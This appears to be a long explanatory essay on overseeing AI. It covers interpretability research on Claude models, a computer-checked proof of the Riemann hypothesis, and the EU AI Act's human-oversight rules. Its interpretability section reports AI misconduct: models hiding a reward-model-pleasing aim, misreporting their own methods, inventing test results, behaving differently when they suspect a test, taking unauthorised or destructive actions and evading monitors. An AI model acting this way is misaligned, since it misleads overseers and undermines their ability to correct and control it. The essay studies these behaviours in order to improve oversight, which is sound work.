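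Ameisen and colleagues recover such concepts by training a second network to reproduce the neurons' output. This network has many more units, called features, and the training penalises it for using many at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical word or part of a word. Researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

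They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the features that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the explanation. The researchers group related features by hand to get a diagram that people can follow. In the Dallas example, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", without going through "Texas".

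This diagram describes the second network, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. The last step is therefore to change something in the original and see what happens. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more demanding test than checking whether damaging a component changes the answer, because the explanation has to predict the new answer.

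### How Claude added 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used the same method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model does two calculations in parallel. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

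The researchers tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time. Without the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. This was still roughly the right size, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The tests support the general idea of two separate calculations, because interfering with one left the other mostly intact, but the researchers could not predict every result.

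When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Tracing showed that it had actually used the same two calculations as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add by a separate process. Nothing suggests that it could observe its own method and chose to misreport it. Whatever the cause, an overseer who asked the model to explain its correct answer would get a false account of how it was calculated.

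The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so its last digit comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who tested the model only on arithmetic would probably never have found this use.

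Other researchers describe addition differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. In their account, a model adds two numbers by combining their positions on the spiral, rather like turning the hands of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues regard this work as complementary to theirs, since a position around a loop can record a last digit and a position along the spiral can record size. But some of the features that Ameisen's team found, such as one for sums beginning with 9, do not fit the spiral.

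A complete account of how a model works is possible if the model is small enough. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a tiny model to add six-digit numbers and worked out the procedure it used. They then copied its parameters into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parameters for both addition and subtraction, much as engineers reuse a component they trust, though the original model only did addition.

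Nobody has an account like that for a commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the second network reproduced the neurons' output with an error of about 22%. In a smaller test model, the second network predicted the same next word as the original model in about half of a set of fairly difficult cases. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model used at each step, so it cannot explain why the model used them.

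These figures measure different things, and Ameisen and colleagues say it is hard to reduce the quality of such explanations to one number. It can also be unclear why the method finds nothing in some cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, "rabbit", were active before it began the second line, which suggests that it was planning the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the method may have missed the planning.

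### Neuroscience methods on a chip with a known design

Researchers can test methods like these on a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to the 6502, the processor in the Apple II. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped all its connections and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

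Neuroscientists learn about a part of the brain by studying what is lost when it is injured. Jonas and Kording imitated this by disabling each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checking whether each game still started. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference to any of them. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that no longer works. A researcher who did not know the design might wrongly conclude that some transistors are dedicated to a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

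The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread.

| Method | What it found | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors that followed brightness closely | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
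| Checking whether activity in one area predicts later activity in another | Some true influences between areas | The method missed at least one influence and found a false one |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The matches are correct but reveal little about how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording had perfect data and could run any experiment, so more data would not have helped. None of the methods led them to the account that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. They concede that a brain is not a processor and that generalising from one to the other requires care, but they see little reason to expect these methods to work better on a brain, which is far more complicated.

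They recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known, isolating one computation at a time, and having a theory of what to look for. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adding circuits could have searched for one. Anthropic's addition study follows some of this advice. It examined features on 10,000 sums of the same form, and the researchers not only disabled components but also predicted the effect of replacing one feature with another.

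However, the way researchers label features resembles the comparison with screen brightness, because a feature may be active whenever a text mentions Texas without doing anything that depends on Texas. Changing the feature and seeing whether the answer changes is a good check on this, but researchers can't use it to find what they have missed. Jonas and Kording could check their results against the known design of the 6502. No such design exists for Claude, so researchers have to test their methods on models like Quirke's, or on models in which someone has deliberately planted a fault.

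### Planted faults and real ones

Jonas and Kording took inspiration from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who argued in 2002 that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. Lindsey and colleagues ran something close to this test on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. The faulty model aimed to get high scores from a reward model, a second AI system that companies often use to score a model's answers during training. This reward model favored some odd features, such as poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The faulty model had also learned not to reveal its aim when asked about it.

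Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the reward model's preferences. It was active in all 100 of their short test conversations, but in only one when the same text was not formatted as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model had ended 42% of its answers to a question about law schools by telling people to call the emergency services about crimes, and 56% by urging them to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

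This reduced the fault without fully repairing it. The extra verse still appeared sometimes, and the parameters that produced it were unchanged. Another of the model's behaviors, recommending chocolate in recipes, depended mostly on separate features unrelated to the reward model's preferences. The researchers also knew beforehand what was wrong, whereas the Voyager engineers had to find their fault first. Once the engineers had moved the damaged code, Voyager's computer worked.

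A newer method requires less advance knowledge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one AI model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary English, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Anthropic trains the describing and reconstructing models together, scoring them on how closely the reconstruction matches the original, and reports that the descriptions become more informative as the score improves.

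The procedure is like having one person translate a letter into French and another translate it back. If the result matches the original, the French was probably good, but the translators might instead have developed a private code. Similarly, a high score does not guarantee that a description is true. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined. In some cases, editing a description and feeding the result back into the model changed its answer, which is good evidence that those descriptions captured something the model was using.

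The method has also helped AI agents find a known fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the fault.

Anthropic now uses these descriptions to check models before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, explains how. An AI investigator read conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as worrying, mostly from an early version of the model. It looked for places where the model's internal activity differed from its written output, and people reviewed the patterns it found.

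In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, producing two versions. It could not run code, but it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". According to a description of its internal activity at that point, it "never actually ran it in the session" and was making up the experiment. An attentive reader could have caught the false claim without this evidence by noticing that no code had run. The internal evidence helps determine whether the model had confused a plan with a result or had represented the claim as false while making it. The first would call for better record-keeping, and the second for more training in honesty.

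In one test, the model behaved well during a long simulated conversation with a lonely user. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested that the model was treating it as a graded exercise. In other cases, it seemed to regard a situation as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Sometimes the descriptions indicated that it had already decided to do something harmful before it reasoned at length about whether to do it. Anthropic had reported in June that an earlier model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task while its internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules.

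Anthropic did not consider the September findings signs of serious misalignment, and said they resembled what it had seen in earlier models. It listed the patterns without saying how common each was. Frequencies would be hard to interpret anyway, because the investigator looked only at conversations that monitoring had flagged.

None of these findings is a repair. When a company dislikes something a model does, it usually trains the model further, which can work without anyone knowing which parameters were responsible. The descriptions could help a company choose what to train, but Dubach warns against rewarding a model when its descriptions look harmless. The model might learn to produce internal activity that the tool describes as harmless while keeping the behaviour, and its overseers could then no longer use the tool to detect it.

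### Reading what the model writes

An easier way to look for a model's reasons is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Readers need no special training to follow most of it. On a long problem, the model uses some of this text as working notes, so the text affects the answer. It can also reveal what the answer hides. When Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to defend claims such as that the moon landing was faked, the model often did so, but acknowledged in its written reasoning that they were false.

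Written reasoning is still weaker evidence than internal activity, because the model produces it the same way as any other text. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to reach, invented an intermediate value, and presented that value as a step towards the answer. Similarly, a pupil who has seen in the answer key that five times some number should equal 4 could write down 0.8 without working it out from the problem, and a teacher checking the multiplication would find no error.

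Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1's reasoning was hard to follow or "unfaithful" slightly more often than Opus 5's, but less often than Mythos 5's. "Unfaithful" here means only that the reasoning would seriously surprise someone who had seen just the model's answer. The measure compares the model's written reasoning with its written answer, so a false account like the one of 36 + 59 could pass. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

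An overseer should still read the reasoning, since this takes little effort and the reasoning sometimes contains an outright admission. But the absence of an admission does not prove that nothing is wrong.

### How complete an account overseers need

Researchers disagree about how far to pursue this work. Lindsey and colleagues state an ambitious goal, which is to reverse engineer how models work so that people can judge whether they are fit for a purpose. The best argument for it is that behavioural tests are becoming harder to interpret, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking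 behavior* (2026), Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Supporters of the ambitious goal can also point out that a model is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record everything in it, alter any part and run it again from the same starting point. Benzon made this comparison too and expected the field to progress, but he doubted that it would yield a full account of how models produce language. He observed that one grammar of English is 1,860 pages long and only describes sentences, without explaining how anyone produces them or combines them into a story. A complete explanation of a language model might be accurate but too long for any overseer to use.

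The alternative is to settle for partial tools and judge a model mainly by what it does. Kroll argues for testing whether a system is fit for its task without first explaining its mechanism, which supports this approach. An official who wants to know whether a model invented a test result doesn't need to know how the model does addition. Anthropic currently works in much this way. For the 5.2 models, it combined monitoring during training, reviews of internal conversations, testing by outside organisations and interpretability research.

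For now, the evidence favours partial tools, because they have produced results on deployed models and nobody has come close to fully explaining one. But they are much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. A description that exposes one invented result is useful even if the method misses nine others. A company that wants to show that its model has no hidden aim, however, has to know how much its tools miss. Researchers can estimate this by planting faults in a model, but the estimate is rough because the faults that matter most may be unlike any they have thought to plant.

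## A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis: trust without understanding

Anyone can check that 36 and 59 make 95 without knowing how Claude added them, and mathematicians have now accepted a much harder result from Claude in a similar way. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. By the next day other mathematicians had confirmed by computer that the proof was correct, although none of them could explain why it worked. This is the strongest example supporting the view that people can trust a machine's work without understanding it.

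Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only on one particular line, apart from a set of already known zeros. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

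Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but published no paper. He had steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then went well beyond what he knew. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

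### How Lean does without a reader

A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line, and a second line can show what it depends on:

```
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
#print axioms two_and_two
```

The statement comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, which makes Lean work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. Lean would reject the theorem if the 4 were a 5. The second line lists the axioms the theorem depends on, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof, and this theorem needs none.

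Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof needs three axioms, all standard in Lean. One of them lets a mathematician pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Checking the list of axioms is important because someone could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line.

Most of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, and nobody has to trust that part. A small program called the kernel receives the proof with every step spelled out and checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Suppose it has already accepted that every multiple of 4 is even and that 36 is a multiple of 4. It will then accept that 36 is even, because one rule lets a general statement apply to a particular case. It would reject "36 is a perfect square" as the next step, because that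 statement is true but doesn't follow from the other two.

The kernel treats a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but human readers don't. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* reported in 2019 that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, believed nobody had ever known every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians accepted it because senior colleagues said it was sound. A computer check requires less faith in the author than that custom does. It also makes Claude's unreliable accounts of its own methods harmless, because the kernel doesn't use them.

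### What people still have to check

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, answered all four in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | How they answered it for the Riemann proof |
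|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts had vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two separate tools compared the statements |
| Could a fault in the checker have let a false proof through? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

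No program can settle the first question. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows both Lean and the theorem can see the mistake in two lines. Deliberate tricks can be equally simple. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny files to test Lean's defences. Three of them used misleading definitions that passed every automatic check, and only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

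The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case. It takes one line to state in Lean: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. People wrote that line before there was a proof to check, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work, so nobody could have changed the statement to suit the proof.

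Other statements are far longer. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that it had proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A statement can also be exact but describe the wrong problem. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that Lean had confirmed the logic of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but that mathematicians were disputing whether it answered the original problem.

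The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of another famous conjecture because of a bug. An outdated version of a second checker, written separately in another programming language, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Independent checkers are good protection only if people keep them up to date.

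Lean now comes with a checker that has been proved sound. As de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and its soundness proof under close human supervision. Relying on this checker alone to verify Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be uncomfortably circular, but the official kernel and other checkers written by people also accepted the proof. Users still have to trust the computers that run these programs and the basic set theory that the soundness proof assumes. An error in the Riemann proof would have had to get past every checker, which is so unlikely that it is no longer reasonable to doubt the result.

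### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had followed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem from beginning to end, and that none could. He didn't deny the theorem, but he argued that believing it meant relying on a computer run as evidence, much as a physicist relies on an experiment, so mathematicians who accepted the proof had changed what they meant by "proof". He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admired a genius called Simon that they came to accept "Simon says" as a proof.

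Checking the proof in Lean answers part of this objection. Nobody can survey 17 million lines, but people can survey the one-line statement and the kernel, and they can repeat the check, which Simon's admirers could not. Sutherland estimates that the check takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, and one of the checkers finished in under four minutes on a large computer. Tymoczko was still right that some of the evidence is empirical, since it depends on machines working properly, but relying on human readers is empirical too. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and could say only that they were 99% sure of it. Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the 1998 proof, then led a project that finished checking it by computer in 2014.

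### What the proof has not given mathematicians

A reader of a proof usually learns why the theorem is true as well as that it is true. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He also pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

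This was already a worry in September, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve important problems and speed up research, but objected that AI companies treat solving problems as a competition. According to 정's Korean report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026), their central claim was that solving problems is only a means to understanding and insight. Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) reports that they also warned that producing results faster, both true and false, makes it harder to check them, pick out the new methods and connect them with earlier work.

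More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections would not age well. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before and that mathematicians can work together to interpret what AI produces.

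They have started to do so with the Riemann proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the one meant to be readable has about 300,000 lines and the most compact has 76,000. At a minute a line, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 136 years to read the original and a little over seven months to read the compact version. Shortening a checked proof is fairly safe, because the checkers can test every new version. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had finished checking the compact version by 26 November.

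Explaining the proof is slower than checking it. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The first, which is the hard one, shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit across arbitrarily distant stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums over that limit, so no such zero exists. The third rules out zeros to the left, because zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, gives more detail but still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical language. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the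 computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

How much the delay matters depends on what people want from the proof. Mathematicians had shown that many other results would follow if the hypothesis, or a more general form of it, were true. Alpöge's proof covers one general form, so the results that needed only that form are now established. People can use those results without understanding the proof. Someone who wants to adapt its method to a different problem must either understand the proof or ask an AI to adapt the method.

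### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain uses aspirin to illustrate the debt that comes with unexplained answers. Chemists discovered the drug in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. The explanation was still useful that late, because it gave researchers ideas for better painkillers.

Zittrain worries more about many such debts at once. Without a theory of how drugs work, researchers can find out whether they are safe together only by trying them. Ten drugs allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow over a million. Even simple systems can go wrong together. In 2011 a biologist found a used textbook about flies on sale for more than $1.7 million. One seller always set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival always set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense by itself, but each round of changes raised both prices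 by about 27%. At one round a day, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million in six weeks.

AI systems built on one another carry a growing risk of error. Suppose a hundred models work in a chain, each is right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chain will be right only about 37% of the time. But if a proof checker is sound, the last of a hundred theorems in a chain is as certain as the first. Mathematicians can therefore build on the Riemann proof without the risk of error growing, though they still have something to explain.

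The amount left to explain can still grow if AI systems keep building on proofs that nobody has read. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. As a remedy, Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" of where society relies on unexplained answers. Lean can supply part of this for mathematics, since it can trace which earlier results a theorem uses. Nobody has anything comparable for the AI models that companies build into their products.

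### Which parts of AI oversight a checker could take over

Checking can replace understanding when people can state exactly what they require and a machine can check whether the result meets it. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives examples from outside mathematics: engineers verify chip designs this way, and French researchers used the method to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only for critical software. If AI can write the proofs, the method should become affordable for much more software.

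Tests, the usual substitute for reading code, cover only the cases somebody tried, while a proof covers every case the requirement describes. The Post Office could have required a proof that Horizon never counted the same pouch of cash twice. The Dalmellington bug would have made that impossible to prove, and the failed attempt would have been a warning before any branch lost money.

Some requirements for AI are just as exact, but others are not.

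| Requirement | Can people state it exactly? | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-written accounting program counts each delivery once | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent cannot pay out more than £500 without a person's approval | Yes | Yes, if ordinary software controls the payments |
| A large language model would never print a certain password, whatever anyone typed | Yes | Not from its parameters, with present methods |
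| A model acts as its users and the public would want | No | No |

The password requirement is exact, but there are far too many possible inputs to try, and nobody knows how to prove that a model with billions of parameters meets it. A simple filter between the model and the user could block the password, and a checker could verify the filter. But the filter would still let through the password spelled backwards, because the requirement doesn't cover that. This is Buzzard's Fermat problem again, and a better checker would not solve it.

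The last requirement is the one overseers care about most. Users often want different things from each other and from the public, and what they want depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. A company can replace the requirement with something a machine can measure, such as a score from a reward model. But the faulty model that Lindsey and colleagues studied added extra verses that no reader had asked for, in order to score well with a reward model. A proof that the model always got a high score would not have shown that it gave readers what they wanted.

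Companies can still derive narrower requirements from the vague one and have a machine check those. For example, a proof could guarantee that the agent never pays more than £500 without approval, but whoever receives the request still has to judge whether the payment is sensible.

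## Rules that require people to understand AI: Article 14 and comprehension audits

A person who approves an AI agent's payments has to know enough to refuse a bad one. The European Union requires this kind of knowledge by law for some AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place on a course.

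A newer proposal, the comprehension audit, would test the people who build AI. Independent auditors would question developers about their own work. If nobody could explain that work, the company would have to halt releases that depend on it. Both approaches need a standard for how much understanding to require when nobody fully understands the systems.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. A company that supplies a high-risk system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

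- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice unexpected behaviour
- (b) remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene or bring the system to a safe stop, for example with a stop button

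Clauses (a) and (c) require less than an understanding of how a system works internally. A recruiter could satisfy much of clause (a) by knowing that a system ranks people who change careers too low, without knowing how it arrives at the ranking. Lawmakers could hardly have required a full account of the mechanism, since nobody can yet give one for a large language model. But the words "properly" and "relevant" leave a lot for courts to decide.

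Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the stop button is much more concrete than the duty to understand the system's limitations. They add that the list in Article 14 never mentions the system's input. A recruiter who doesn't know what information the system received about an applicant may not be able to tell whether its score makes sense.

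Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

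None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties will apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

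### Four conditions for one overseer

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define "effective". Sterz and colleagues propose that overseers are effective if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an AI system ranks them. A reviewer has to make sure the ranking is fair before a manager invites the top ten to interview. The system marks people down for gaps in employment, so a well-qualified applicant who spent three years raising a child ranks 140th.

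| Condition | What it means | How the reviewer could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to make a real difference to the outcome | The reviewer can flag the ranking, but nobody reads the flags |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to reduce it | The screen shows only the top ten, so the applicant in 140th place is invisible |
| Self-control | Being able to choose an action and carry it out | After 100 sensible rankings, the reviewer's mind wanders |
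| Fitting intentions | Wanting to do what the role requires | The reviewer's bonus depends on filling the job quickly |

To help this applicant, the reviewer needs to know that gaps lower the score and that the applicant's gap has an innocent explanation. The reviewer can correct the ranking without knowing how the model's parameters represent a gap, though that knowledge might help an engineer fix the system.

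According to Sterz and colleagues, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. So a company cannot make a reviewer responsible just by putting "oversight" in a job description. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026), an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

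The AI Act covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well, but barely addresses intentions. A law can't make a reviewer care about fairness, but it could forbid employers from assigning reviews to someone who gains from ignoring unfairness. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict.

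Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions will miss problems that don't show up in a single ranking. Suppose a system leads companies to invite 30% of male applicants and 24% of equally qualified women. If ten women apply for a job, they receive on average 0.6 fewer invitations than ten equally qualified men would, which no reviewer could notice. Among 10,000 women, the difference is 600 invitations. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone examines combined results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no means of preventing.

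Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and check those areas, or to concentrate on borderline grades. This is a good practical reason for clause (a), since overseers who know a system's limitations can spend their time where it is most likely to be wrong.

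### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

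An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them three times as often as they were correct. American judges tend to err in the other direction, frequently overriding a program's advice to release defendants before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

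Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually recommend explanations and transparency to help overseers understand the system. But studies found that explanations did not help people make better use of predictions. Some explanations, even ones unrelated to how the program worked, made people trust wrong advice more. In another study, people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting its mistakes. Clause (b) of Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but this may not help much either, since the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

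These findings count against a simple version of the argument that understanding gives control. However, understanding a system from the inside, as opposed to reading an explanation on a screen, would let an overseer form a suspicion and test it, which few of the officials in these studies could have done.

Second, Green argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use them if they may not change any.

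Overseers also make convenient scapegoats. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the technology also blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department, not the detective, had decided to use it.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. If an agency can't show that an algorithm is fit for its purpose, adding a human reviewer should not be enough to justify adopting it.

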